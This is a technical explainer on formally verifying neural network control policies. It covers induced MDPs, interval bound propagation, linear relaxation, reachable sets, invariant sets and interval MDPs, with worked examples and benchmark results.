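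In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained neural networks to imitate an optimal taxi driver and selected five that behaved identically when the taxi had to complete five jobs. When they increased the number of jobs to seven, two of the networks never finished, and at nine, none did. A majority vote among the five succeeded with probability 1 up to seven jobs and probability 0 from eight jobs onward. But a permissive policy that allowed any action chosen by at least one network scored 1 up to ten jobs.

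This last score is a maximum. It shows that some way of choosing among the networks' actions completes all ten jobs, but someone still has to find it. The paper lists the score next to those of the individual networks and concludes that the permissive policy outperforms them, which compares a best case with the performance of fixed policies. Each network complies with the permissive policy and scores 0 at ten jobs, so the minimum there is 0. The result therefore shows only that an arbitrary compliant policy will score between 0 and 1.

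The permissive policy is more useful for finding a good policy. Its induced MDP had 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 for the full environment, and still contained an optimal policy.

The best possible value is also a useful benchmark for a trained policy. Gross (*COOL-MC*, 2026) verified a policy for maintaining a network of bridges and found a 3.5% probability of violating the safety requirement over the planning horizon. The minimum over all policies was 0%, so the violations were avoidable in this model. The model's transition probabilities were made up rather than measured.

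### When the support contains every action

In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so the support of a softmax policy is the whole action set in every state, and the induced MDP is the reachable part of the environment's MDP. A verifier that uses only the support therefore computes what the worst possible policy could do in this environment, and gives the same result for a well-trained network as for an untrained one. Language models have the same problem, since they usually draw each token from a softmax distribution.

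In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) trained ordinary policies and policies that run on simulated quantum circuits for the same tasks, and built the exact Markov chain for each policy. The two chains for each task had the same numbers of states and transitions, which he attributes to both policies giving every action a nonzero probability. But in Freeway, the ordinary policy got the chicken across with probability 0.7 and the quantum policy with probability 0.621. In Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, the probability of one unsafe route was 0.061 for the ordinary policy and 0.124 for the quantum one. An analysis of the induced MDP would give both policies the same bounds, so it would not show that the quantum policy takes this route about twice as often.

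Policies for continuous actions, such as steering angles or motor forces, usually have the same problem. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the agent draws its action from the corresponding Gaussian distribution, which has positive density everywhere, so every action is in its support. Suppose a car's policy has a mean steering angle of 0° and a standard deviation of 1°. The car steers more than 6° to either side about twice in a billion decisions, and more than 30° with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷.

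Real actuators have limits, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several ways to keep actions within them: clipping, squashing the sample with the tanh function, and using a Beta distribution, which is defined on a bounded interval. With these methods, the support of the action distribution generally still fills the whole allowed range. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) points out that clipping changes the action the environment receives, so a verifier has to model the clipped action rather than the original sample.

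Some distributions do exclude part of the range. *q-exponential family for policy optimization* (2024) tests light-tailed q-Gaussian policies, whose density is exactly zero outside a bounded region. The support then narrows the set of possible actions, but training on recorded data becomes harder. The learning algorithm needs the logarithm of each recorded action's density, which is minus infinity for an action outside the support. The paper replaces such an action with the nearest one from a sample of the policy's own actions.

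The exactness proof also needs changing for continuous actions, because any single angle has probability zero. If an interval of angles within the support leads to a collision, the policy chooses one of them with positive probability, and the alarm is correct. But if only one angle leads to a collision, the over-approximation contains an unsafe state that the policy reaches with probability zero.

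A verifier can shrink the support by leaving out very unlikely actions, but it then has to account for the behaviour it has omitted.

### Following only the most probable action

Before Gross and Spieker's work, COOL-MC handled stochastic policies by assuming that the agent always takes its most probable action. This makes the model smaller, but it under-approximates the policy's behaviour and can miss failures. On the ledge, the most probable action is always FORWARD, so the method returns a failure probability of 0 instead of 0.095. It would still return 0 if the robot took OFF with probability 0.49 in each step, although such a robot would almost certainly fall within 100 steps. The method can also overestimate the failure probability. Over a single step, it would return 1 for a robot that takes OFF with probability 0.51.

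Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with their own method and with a check of the environment alone, which lets the model checker choose any action. They used three environments: Freeway; Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall and has to dodge falling objects; and Avoidance, the grid with two moving obstacles. The table gives the number of states in each model and the probability that Storm computed.

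| Event | Most probable action only | Stochastic policy | Environment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken gets across | 123 states, 0.7 | 496 states, 0.7 | 496 states, 1 |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 8,192 states, 0 | 40,960 states, 1 | 40,960 states, 1 |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 625 states, 0.84 | 15,625 states, 0.84 | 15,625 states, 1 |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0 for a policy that eventually collides with probability 1. Its values for the other two games are correct to the stated precision, but a user cannot tell from the output alone which results are correct.

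The middle column is exact, apart from Storm's small numerical error. Gross and Spieker use the induced MDP only to find the reachable states and then restore the policy's probabilities, so their results aren't conservative in the way the induced MDP's would be. This is why they obtain 0.84 for Avoidance, where the environment alone gives 1. In his 2025 work on quantum policies, Gross builds the Markov chain directly from the actions with nonzero probability.

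The collision probability of 1 in Crazy Climber comes from a query with no time limit, so it doesn't show how long the player usually survives. In a finite chain, a probability of 1 means that a collision remains possible from every state the player can reach before one happens. Any other policy with the same support would also collide with probability 1, even if it took risky actions a thousand times less often.

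In all three games, the stochastic policy reaches as many states as the environment allows. Gross and Spieker write that checking the environment alone involves more states than either of the other methods, but their figures show this only for the comparison with the shortcut. The environment has more transitions, for example 2,800 against 2,000 in Freeway, but this doesn't show that the policy ruled out any actions, because a Markov chain merges actions that lead to the same next state into one transition. Checking the environment alone was much faster because it required no queries to the network. It took 0.4 seconds for Crazy Climber, compared with about 22 minutes for the stochastic policy.

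For a deterministic policy, modelling only the actions it chooses can greatly reduce the number of states. In the 2022 experiments with COOL-MC, the taxi environment had 8,576 states, but one trained policy reached only 252. Gross (2026) relies on the same effect in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* to analyse treatment policies in a model derived from about 17,000 patient records. The reduction is valid if the deployed program always takes the most probable action. The model built from those actions is then exact, while the model built from every action of nonzero probability describes a different policy from the one deployed.

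## Computing reachable sets for neural network policies

A verifier cannot query the network in every state when positions and speeds are real numbers. It can instead take a region of states, work out every action the network might choose somewhere in that region, and follow the region through time. Analysing many states at once can cause false alarms, even if the policy is deterministic.

### One step of the loop

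Consider a shuttle on a straight track. Its state consists of its position x, in metres from the middle of the track, and its speed v, in metres per second, which stays the same throughout a run. Once a second, a network chooses FORWARD, which adds v to x, or BACK, which subtracts v from x. The shuttle starts with x between −2 and 2 and v between 7 and 8, and the track ends at x = 12. The verifier works as follows:

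1. Take a box of states, initially −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 7 ≤ v ≤ 8.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the box.
3. List every action that these bounds allow.
4. Compute the successors of the box under each listed action. After FORWARD, x lies between −2 + 7 = 5 and 2 + 8 = 10.
5. Enclose the successors in new boxes, check them for unsafe states, and repeat.

If the bounds also allowed BACK, there would be another box with x between −10 and −5. The verifier could keep both boxes, but then the number of boxes might double at every step. Alternatively, it could merge them into one box from −10 to 10, which would include ten metres of track that no shuttle can occupy after one step. For a stochastic policy, the verifier could also bound the probability of each action over the box.

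### Interval bound propagation by hand

Suppose the network has two ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output m, which is the score of FORWARD minus the score of BACK:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), m = 1.5 + h₁ − 2h₂.

The shuttle goes forward if m is positive and back otherwise. This network is small enough to analyse completely. The output m is 1.5 for x up to −1, rises to 3.5 at x = 1, and then falls as 4.5 − x, so the shuttle turns back once x reaches 4.5. Over the starting box, m ranges from 1.5 to 3.5, so the shuttle goes forward from every point in it.

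Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper bound through the network, layer by layer. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bounds of the inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of those with negative weights. The upper bound does the opposite. ReLU never decreases, so the verifier can simply apply it to both bounds:

- x + 1 lies in [−1, 3], so h₁ lies in [0, 3].
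- x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1].
- m lies between 1.5 + 0 − 2 · 1 = −0.5 and 1.5 + 3 − 2 · 0 = 4.5.

The computed range is 5 wide, compared with a true width of 2. It includes negative values, so the verifier must also allow BACK. The lower bound combines h₁ = 0, which requires x ≤ −1, with h₂ = 1, which requires x = 2. No x satisfies both, but the intervals don't record that the two neurons share an input.

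### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep track of the shared input by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. Li, Song and Li describe this method in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron, with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is already linear on this range. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier uses

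αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU curve at l and u. The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

A lower bound on m needs a lower bound on h₁ and an upper bound on h₂, because h₂ has a negative weight. These are h₁ ≥ α(x + 1) and h₂ ≤ (x + 2)/4, which together give

m ≥ 1.5 + α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/2.

With α = ½, the terms in x cancel and m is at least 1, so the verifier has now ruled out BACK. A slope of α = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.5, and α = 0 gives −0.5, which is no better than interval propagation. The same method gives an upper bound of 3.75.

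The gap between the upper line and the ReLU curve is widest at z = 0, where it equals u|l|/(u + |l|). A wider input range doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap. In an example from Li and colleagues, a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 18 has a maximum gap of 1.8, while one whose input ranges from −4 to 4 has a maximum gap of 2.

Linear relaxation takes more computation than interval propagation, but much of that computation runs well on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which won that year's contest, runs linear relaxation on graphics processors and improves the slopes by gradient ascent. A linear programming solver could instead find the best bound that all the inequalities together allow. Li and colleagues decided against this because such solvers usually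 run on ordinary processors and become a bottleneck when a verifier has thousands of subproblems to solve in parallel.

### Exact encodings

Treating the two cases of a ReLU neuron separately removes the gap. In the shuttle's network, h₂ is zero for x ≤ 1, so m = 1.5 + h₁, which lies between 1.5 and 3.5. On the rest of the box, where x ≥ 1, both neurons are linear and m = 4.5 − x, which lies between 2.5 and 3.5. Combining the two cases gives the true range, 1.5 to 3.5.

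Mixed-integer programming automates this with a variable δ for each unstable neuron, which must be 0 or 1. The neuron's output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These conditions force h to equal z when δ = 1 and to be zero when δ = 0. A solver then finds the smallest and largest m over all values of x and δ.

| Method | Bounds on m | Actions allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
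| Interval propagation | −0.5 to 4.5 | FORWARD, BACK | about two runs of the network |
| Linear relaxation | 1 to 3.75 | FORWARD | more passes, plus a search for good slopes |
| Exact encoding | 1.5 to 3.5 | FORWARD | exponential in the worst case |

With 300 unstable neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Solvers can discard most of them in large groups, but not always. Many verifiers therefore use branch-and-bound, which starts with a relaxation and splits a neuron or an input range only where the bounds are inconclusive. This can still take too long. In one set of tests that Ladner and colleagues include, the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 checks, or between 1.3% and 14.3% of the checks for each network.

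### How the reachable set grows

An exact analysis of the network doesn't guarantee an exact reachable set. Even if the verifier computes exactly which action the shuttle takes at every x, enclosing the states in boxes can add states the shuttle can't reach.

After one step, x is between 5 and 10. The shuttle turns back everywhere in this range, so the next box runs from 5 − 8 = −3 to 10 − 7 = 3. But every real shuttle has now returned to its starting point, between −2 and 2. The box is too wide because it does not keep the correlation between position and speed. It includes a shuttle at x = 5 with a speed of 8, although only a shuttle with a speed of 7 can be there.

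At the third step, the box runs from 4 to 11 and includes positions below the turning point of 4.5. The verifier therefore has to include shuttles that move forward again, and at the fourth step the box reaches x = 12.5, beyond the end of the track. This is a false alarm, because no real shuttle gets past x = 10.

Losing the correlation between a state and the action chosen there can make a good controller look unstable. Suppose a network corrects a steering error x by adding −x/2. The error then halves at every step, so if it starts between −2 and 2, it is between −1 and 1 after one step. A verifier that keeps only the intervals [−2, 2] for the error and [−1, 1] for the correction gets [−3, 3] for the next error, and its bound grows by half at every step. CROWN-Reach, one of the tools in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), avoids this by combining linear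 bounds on the network's output with its model of the physical system, which preserves the action's dependence on the state.

Excess also arises when the verifier encloses a set of states in a simple shape that doesn't fit it exactly. For example, when a frictionless pendulum makes small swings, its angle and speed trace a circle if plotted on suitable scales. If a square of starting states turns by 45° per step, the smallest upright box around it after one step is √2 (about 1.41) times as wide. If the verifier then turns that box and encloses it in a new one at every step, the width grows by the same factor each time. After eight steps the real states are back in the original square, but the box is 16 times as wide.

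### Shapes that fit better

A template fixes the directions in which the verifier measures a set. For a rectangle, the verifier records the smallest and largest value of each variable. For an octagon, it also records bounds on the sum and difference of every pair of variables. In the shuttle example, the octagon after the first step bounds x − v between −2 and 2. The return step subtracts v from x, so the next position is between −2 and 2, and this bound is exact. If the pendulum's states turn by 45° per step, octagons also fit them exactly, but if the states turn by 30°, octagons do not.

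With n variables, a box needs 2n bounds and an octagon needs 2n². For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, that is 24 bounds for a box and 288 for an octagon. More general templates can use any directions, but the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem for each direction at every step. If it combines the template with an exact encoding of the network, each of these optimisation problems is a mixed-integer problem.

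Zonotopes keep correlations differently, by writing each state as a fixed centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The shuttle's starting states are x = 2λ₁ and v = 7.5 + 0.5λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ each lie between −1 and 1. After FORWARD, x is 7.5 + 2λ₁ + 0.5λ₂. After BACK, the speed cancels out and x is 2λ₁ again.

Policies choose different actions in different regions, and cutting a zonotope along a decision boundary usually leaves pieces that are not zonotopes. The verifier then has to enclose each piece in a new zonotope. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) supports both zonotopes and boxes. It uses zonotopes for a car in a valley, where position and speed are strongly linked, and boxes for a cart balancing a pole, where the policy often switches actions.

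### Measuring the excess

The policies in *VESPA* are decision trees, not neural networks. Each leaf of a tree assigns one action to a box of states, so a verifier can split a box along the boundaries between leaves without adding any states. This makes it easier to study the other sources of over-approximation.

König and colleagues sampled 18,581 boxes from the verification of seven pole-balancing policies and compared each computed successor box with the smallest box containing the true successors. The median excess was between 0.001% and 0.02% of the true width, depending on the variable. But this comparison does not count the states in the smallest box that are not true successors. In the shuttle example, the measured excess would be zero at every step, and the verifier would still raise its false alarm.

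A different test shows that the excess affects the verdicts. For 18 policies, König and colleagues took the part of the starting region that led to the first violation, split it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the verifier had originally found a violation. They explain that when a box slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf, the verifier has to follow an additional piece with a different action.

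Many of the alarms were still correct. None of the 21 trees trained with an older method passed verification for 200 steps, and the researchers found real failures for 20 of them by sampling 100 million starting states. One of these trees failed from only 12 of those states. In the valley task, a car has to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. Of 2,737 starting regions without a proof, 98.6% contained a start from which the car missed the goal.

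*VESPA* also trains policies further by starting half of the training episodes in states that led to the violations. For pole balancing, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 after the same amount of ordinary training. No policy passed all 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. In the valley task, 53 of 60 runs ended with a full proof, compared with 46 of 60 for ordinary training.

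### Proofs for unlimited time

Computing reachable sets step by step proves safety only up to the last step computed. An invariant set extends the proof to unlimited time. It has to meet three conditions:

- It contains every starting state.
- From any state in the set, the policy and environment can lead only to states in the set.
- It contains no unsafe state.

By induction, the system then never leaves the set and never becomes unsafe.

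For the shuttle, let A be the set of states with −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, and B the set with −2 ≤ x − v ≤ 2, where v is between 7 and 8 in both. From A, the shuttle always goes forward and lands in B. In B, x is at least 5, so the shuttle always goes back and lands in A. The union of A and B is therefore an invariant set in which x never exceeds 10, which proves that the shuttle never leaves the track. A verifier that uses octagons finds this set after two steps, when the new states all lie in a region it has already covered. If it uses boxes instead, the boxes keep growing, so the new states never all lie in a covered region.

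In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021), Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker used invariant sets to verify neural network policies. They enclosed the states in template shapes and used mixed-integer programming to analyse the network.

An invariant can also come from physics. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a car has to avoid hitting the one ahead. The invariant requires that it could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible:

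xₑ + vₑ²/(2b) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2B).

Here xₑ and vₑ are the position and speed of the controlled car, and xₒ and vₒ are those of the car ahead. L is the length of a car, b is the controlled car's minimum guaranteed braking, and B is the maximum braking of the car ahead. The fractions are stopping distances. The verifier then has to check only single decisions, confirming that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network chooses an action that preserves it. If the check succeeds, the proof covers trips of any length.

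For the study's first network, the verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of states containing violations. The researchers then trained a smaller network in traffic where the other cars braked hard more often. It completed 1,000 test drives without a crash, even with the car ahead braking hard. But after 1.9 hours, the verifier had found 11,059 such regions for this network.

To check whether these violations mattered, the researchers simulated a drive from one state in each region. The second network crashed in 8,713 drives when the car ahead braked hard and in 4,852 under the simulator's usual traffic model. In 40 and 181 of these cases respectively, the simulated car also crashed when it braked as hard as it could, which contradicts the proof and was caused by the simulator's coarse time step. With a finer time step, full braking prevented all of these crashes, but the network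 still crashed in almost all of these cases. The number of regions does not measure how much of the state space is unsafe, because regions can differ greatly in size. But most of the second network's regions contained at least one state from which it crashed in the simulator.

### What current tools can prove

The ARCH-COMP competition compares tools that verify a neural network together with the physical system it controls. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 tasks. Sasaki and colleagues report the following times for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, attempted fewer tasks.

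| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking below a speed limit | undecided | no result | undecided |

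CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 640 boxes for the ordinary obstacle-avoiding network but only 25 for the robust one. The two networks have the same number of neurons, so size doesn't explain the difference. The training algorithm for the robust network worked with sets of states instead of single states.

Splitting the starting region reduces the over-approximation, but the number of boxes grows quickly. Halving a box along each of 12 variables gives 4,096 boxes, and halving those the same way gives almost 17 million. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after shrinking the starting range of each of six variables a hundredfold, which leaves a trillionth of the original region.

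In the docking task, simulated runs stayed stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the form of the requirement, which is a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Both speed and distance are nonlinear functions of the state variables. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

Frequent decisions also make verification harder. In the competition's pole-balancing task, the network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA verified it, and only after reducing each side of the starting box to 40% of its length. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that acting so often makes the computed sets more conservative.

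The networks in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, whereas one single-decision task in the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition used the same tasks as in 2025, and the tools' verdicts were essentially the same, although JuliaReach was several times faster on some tasks.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

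ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid other aircraft, has long been a standard test for neural network verifiers. The benchmark has 45 networks with 300 neurons each and 186 checks, which cover single pieces of advice rather than whole encounters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check.

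ARCH-COMP includes a related system, VerticalCAS, with a model of the aircraft's movement. Every second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot whether to climb or descend. In the test, another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten steps. The pilot can follow most advice with any of three accelerations, and the requirement must hold whichever ones the pilot chooses.

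The tools simplified the task by fixing how the pilot chooses an acceleration. If the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the system is safe for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and unsafe for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, only the slowest descent is safe. At 22.5 feet per second, the system can therefore be unsafe even though it is proved safe for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration.

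Even the proof for the slowest descent doesn't cover everything a pilot might do. A pilot who chooses among three accelerations at each of ten steps can produce up to 59,049 sequences, and a choice that increases the distance now might lead a network to give worse advice later. To cover every sequence, the verifier would have to follow every allowed acceleration at each step, as it already follows every action the network might choose.

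## Bounding the failure probability with probability intervals

A reachable set contains every state the system can reach, but it does not include how likely the system is to reach them. To bound the failure probability, a verifier must track probabilities as it groups states. This is easy when the probabilities are the same throughout a group. When they vary, the verifier can keep a lower and an upper bound on each.

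### Groups with fixed probabilities

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies deterministic policies on machines that sometimes carry out a command wrongly. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, requires an exact model of the environment and the probability of each fault. In the experiments, actions were "sticky", meaning the machine performed the chosen action twice in one step with probability 0.2.

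Suppose the shuttle's actions are sticky too. From its starting box, where the network always chooses FORWARD, a single move takes it to an x between 5 and 10, as before. A double move takes it to an x between 12 and 18, at or beyond the end of the track. The single move has probability 0.8 and the double move 0.2 wherever in the box the shuttle starts, so these probabilities are exact for the whole box.

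A box can also straddle a boundary between actions. The network selects forward below x = 4.5 and back above it, so a box from 4 to 11 has two parts. To find such parts, MOSAIC bounds the network's output over the box and halves the box whenever the bounds allow more than one action. Within each part, the action and its fault probabilities are fixed. The result is an MDP whose states are boxes and whose choices are the parts of a box. These choices represent uncertainty about where in the box the system is, not decisions by the policy.

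MOSAIC counts a box as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The MDP's maximum failure probability is therefore an upper bound on the true failure probability from every state in the starting box. The minimum is not a valid lower bound, because a box that barely touches the unsafe region counts as a certain failure. For a lower bound, a verifier would have to count as unsafe only boxes that lie wholly inside the unsafe region.

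The verifier groups states because there are infinitely many starting states. With only one, a computer could check every run, since a sticky action has two outcomes and seven steps produce at most 128 runs. Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC over seven steps on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a cart balancing a pole, which has four. For the pendulum, the MDP had up to about 160,000 states and verification took roughly 50 minutes. For the cart, it had up to about 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. Fifty rounds of splitting raised the number of states for the pendulum to about 225,000 and revealed new starting regions with a failure probability of zero.

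### Interval MDPs

This method does not work for a stochastic policy with a softmax output, because the action probabilities usually change slightly from one state to the next. The probabilities still vary within each part of a box, however finely the verifier divides it. In 2022, Bacci and Parker therefore replaced the plain MDP with an interval MDP.

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within these intervals and add up to 1 for each state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) traces such models to separate work in formal verification and AI.

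Bacci and Parker build their interval MDP from two approximations:

- The environment abstraction Ê maps an abstract state ŝ and an action a to an abstract state that contains the successor E(s, a) of every real state s in ŝ.
- The policy abstraction gives bounds π_L(ŝ, a) and π_U(ŝ, a) such that π_L(ŝ, a) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ π_U(ŝ, a) for every s in ŝ.

If the two policy bounds are too far apart, the verifier splits ŝ into parts ŝ₁, …, ŝₘ and computes new bounds for each. As in MOSAIC, the parts become the choices of the model. From part ŝⱼ, the transition to Ê(ŝⱼ, a) has the probability interval [π_L(ŝⱼ, a), π_U(ŝⱼ, a)]. If several actions lead to the same abstract state, the verifier sums their lower bounds and upper bounds separately.

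### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration computes the maximum failure probability of an interval MDP. It uses the same recursion as for an ordinary MDP, but at each step it also picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

Consider the robot on the ledge again, and suppose that its probability of stepping off varies along the ledge but always stays between 0.0005 and 0.002. The interval MDP has two states, "on the ledge" and "fallen". Let xₖ be the maximum probability of falling within k steps. Then x₀ = 0 and

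xₖ = max over p from 0.0005 to 0.002 of p · 1 + (1 − p) · xₖ₋₁.

Having fallen is worse than still being on the ledge, so the maximum is always at p = 0.002. This gives x₁ = 0.002, x₂ = 0.003996 and, after 100 steps, x₁₀₀ = 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181. Taking the best case at every step gives 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So the robot's failure probability over 100 steps is between 0.049 and 0.181, whereas the induced MDP allows anything from 0 to 1. These bounds prove a requirement of "at most 0.2" and refute "at most 0.04", but leave "at most 0.1" undecided.

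A small uncertainty per step can become large over a long run. The same interval gives a failure probability between 0.005 and 0.020 over ten steps, and between 0.39 and 0.86 over 1,000 steps.

With more than two successors, the verifier also has to make sure that the worst-case probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an action has three possible successors:

| Successor | Its failure probability | Interval | Worst case |
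|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Near the obstacle | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Clear of the obstacle | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.55 |

Suilen and colleagues describe a simple way to find the last column. The verifier first assigns each successor its lower bound. These bounds add up to 0.61, which leaves 0.39 to distribute. The verifier adds as much of this as possible to the worst successor, then to the next worst, until nothing is left. Collision gets 0.04, "near" gets 0.30 and "clear" gets the remaining 0.05. The maximum failure probability is then 0.05 · 1 + 0.40 · 0.2 + 0.55 · 0.1 = 0.185. Distributing the 0.39 in the opposite order gives the minimum, 0.119.

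The calculation needs only sorting and addition, so it adds little computation to solving the model. According to *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), PRISM and Storm implement robust value iteration.

A lower bound of zero needs care when there is no time limit. If the robot circling in a loop leaves for its charger with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 at each step, it reaches the charger almost surely. But if the lower bound is 0, the minimum probability of reaching the charger is also 0, as in the induced MDP. Suilen and colleagues therefore require a positive lower bound for every transition that exists. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that over-approximation can create zero lower bounds by enlarging reachable sets until they include transitions that never occurred in the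 sampled data.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Bacci and Parker's main theorem is that the maximum failure probability of the interval MDP bounds the true failure probability from above, for every real state in the initial abstract state. Let fₖ(s) be the true probability of failing within k steps from s, and let Fₖ(ŝ) be the value that robust value iteration computes for ŝ. Then fₖ(s) ≤ Fₖ(ŝ) whenever s is in ŝ.

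If s is unsafe, then ŝ counts as unsafe and has the value 1, so the claim holds. It also holds for a safe state with no steps left, since the true failure probability is then 0. Now suppose it holds for k − 1 steps, and let ŝⱼ be the part of ŝ that contains s. For a deterministic environment,

fₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · fₖ₋₁(E(s, a)) ≤ Σₐ π(a|s) · Fₖ₋₁(Ê(ŝⱼ, a)) ≤ Fₖ(ŝ).

The first inequality holds because Ê(ŝⱼ, a) contains the real successor E(s, a). The second holds because the policy's probabilities lie within the intervals and add up to 1, so they are among the distributions over which robust value iteration takes the worst case.

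The published proof differs at this last step. It replaces all the action probabilities with their upper bounds, which can add up to more than 1. On the ledge, the upper bounds are 0.002 for OFF and 0.9995 for FORWARD. Using both at every step gives 0.195 after 100 steps instead of 0.181, and with no time limit the result tends to 4, which cannot be a probability. The published argument therefore doesn't establish the bound that the model checker computes. The theorem is still correct, and using the policy's own probabilities repairs the proof.

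### Bounds on softmax probabilities

The policy abstraction needs bounds on the probability of each action over a whole abstract state. Bacci and Parker encode the network as a mixed-integer program and compute the lowest and highest score of each action, which requires solving 2k optimisation problems for k actions. Softmax isn't linear, so they apply it afterwards.

Suppose the score zᵢ of each action i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(zⱼ) gives

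pⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)), summed over i ≠ j.

This probability rises with the action's own score and falls as any other score rises. It is therefore highest when zⱼ is at its upper bound and all the other scores are at their lower bounds:

pⱼ ≤ exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ exp(lᵢ)), summed over i ≠ j.

Swapping the roles of the bounds gives the lower limit:

pⱼ ≥ exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + Σ exp(uᵢ)), summed over i ≠ j.

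The upper bound printed in Bacci and Parker's paper wrongly has 1 − lᵢ in place of lᵢ. If there are two actions and both scores are exactly 0 throughout the abstract state, each action has a probability of 0.5, and the correct formula gives this value as the upper bound. The printed formula gives 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, so a verifier that used it could classify an unsafe policy as safe. If both scores are 5, the printed formula gives an upper bound of about 0.9999, which is too high. The error may be just a misprint, but the paper's numerical results are guaranteed bounds only if the software used the correct formula.

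*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same bounds in a more general form, based on the differences between scores. A verifier can always derive bounds on these differences from separate bounds on the scores, but bounding the differences directly can be tighter because the scores come from the same network and often rise and fall together.

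Suppose that along the ledge the score of FORWARD lies between 7 and 9 and the score of OFF lies between 0.5 and 1.5. From these bounds alone, the difference could be from 5.5 to 8.5, so the probability of OFF lies between 0.0002 and 0.0041. If the verifier finds that the actual difference stays between 6.2 and 7.6, the probability lies between 0.0005 and 0.002. Over 100 steps, this lowers the upper bound on the failure probability from 0.33 to about 0.18.

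With two actions, exact bounds on the difference give exact bounds on the probabilities, and computing them requires solving two optimisation problems instead of four. With k actions, bounding the differences requires solving k(k − 1) problems, or 90 for ten actions, compared with 20 for separate bounds. With more than two actions, the probability bounds may also be inexact, because the extreme differences for different pairs of actions may occur in different states.

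### The experiments of 2022

Bacci and Parker tested their method on three small control problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. In each case, they looked for the longest horizon they could verify within three hours.

Two settings controlled the precision. The first was a maximum width for the probability intervals. If an action's interval in an abstract state was wider than this, the verifier split the state. To save time, it first compared the policy's probabilities at 1,000 sampled points, and solved the optimisation problems only if the sample hadn't already shown that a split was necessary. The second setting was whether to merge abstract states. With merging on, the verifier replaced any new abstract state that lay inside an earlier one with the earlier, larger state. Merging is sound and keeps the model small, but it adds behaviour to the model.

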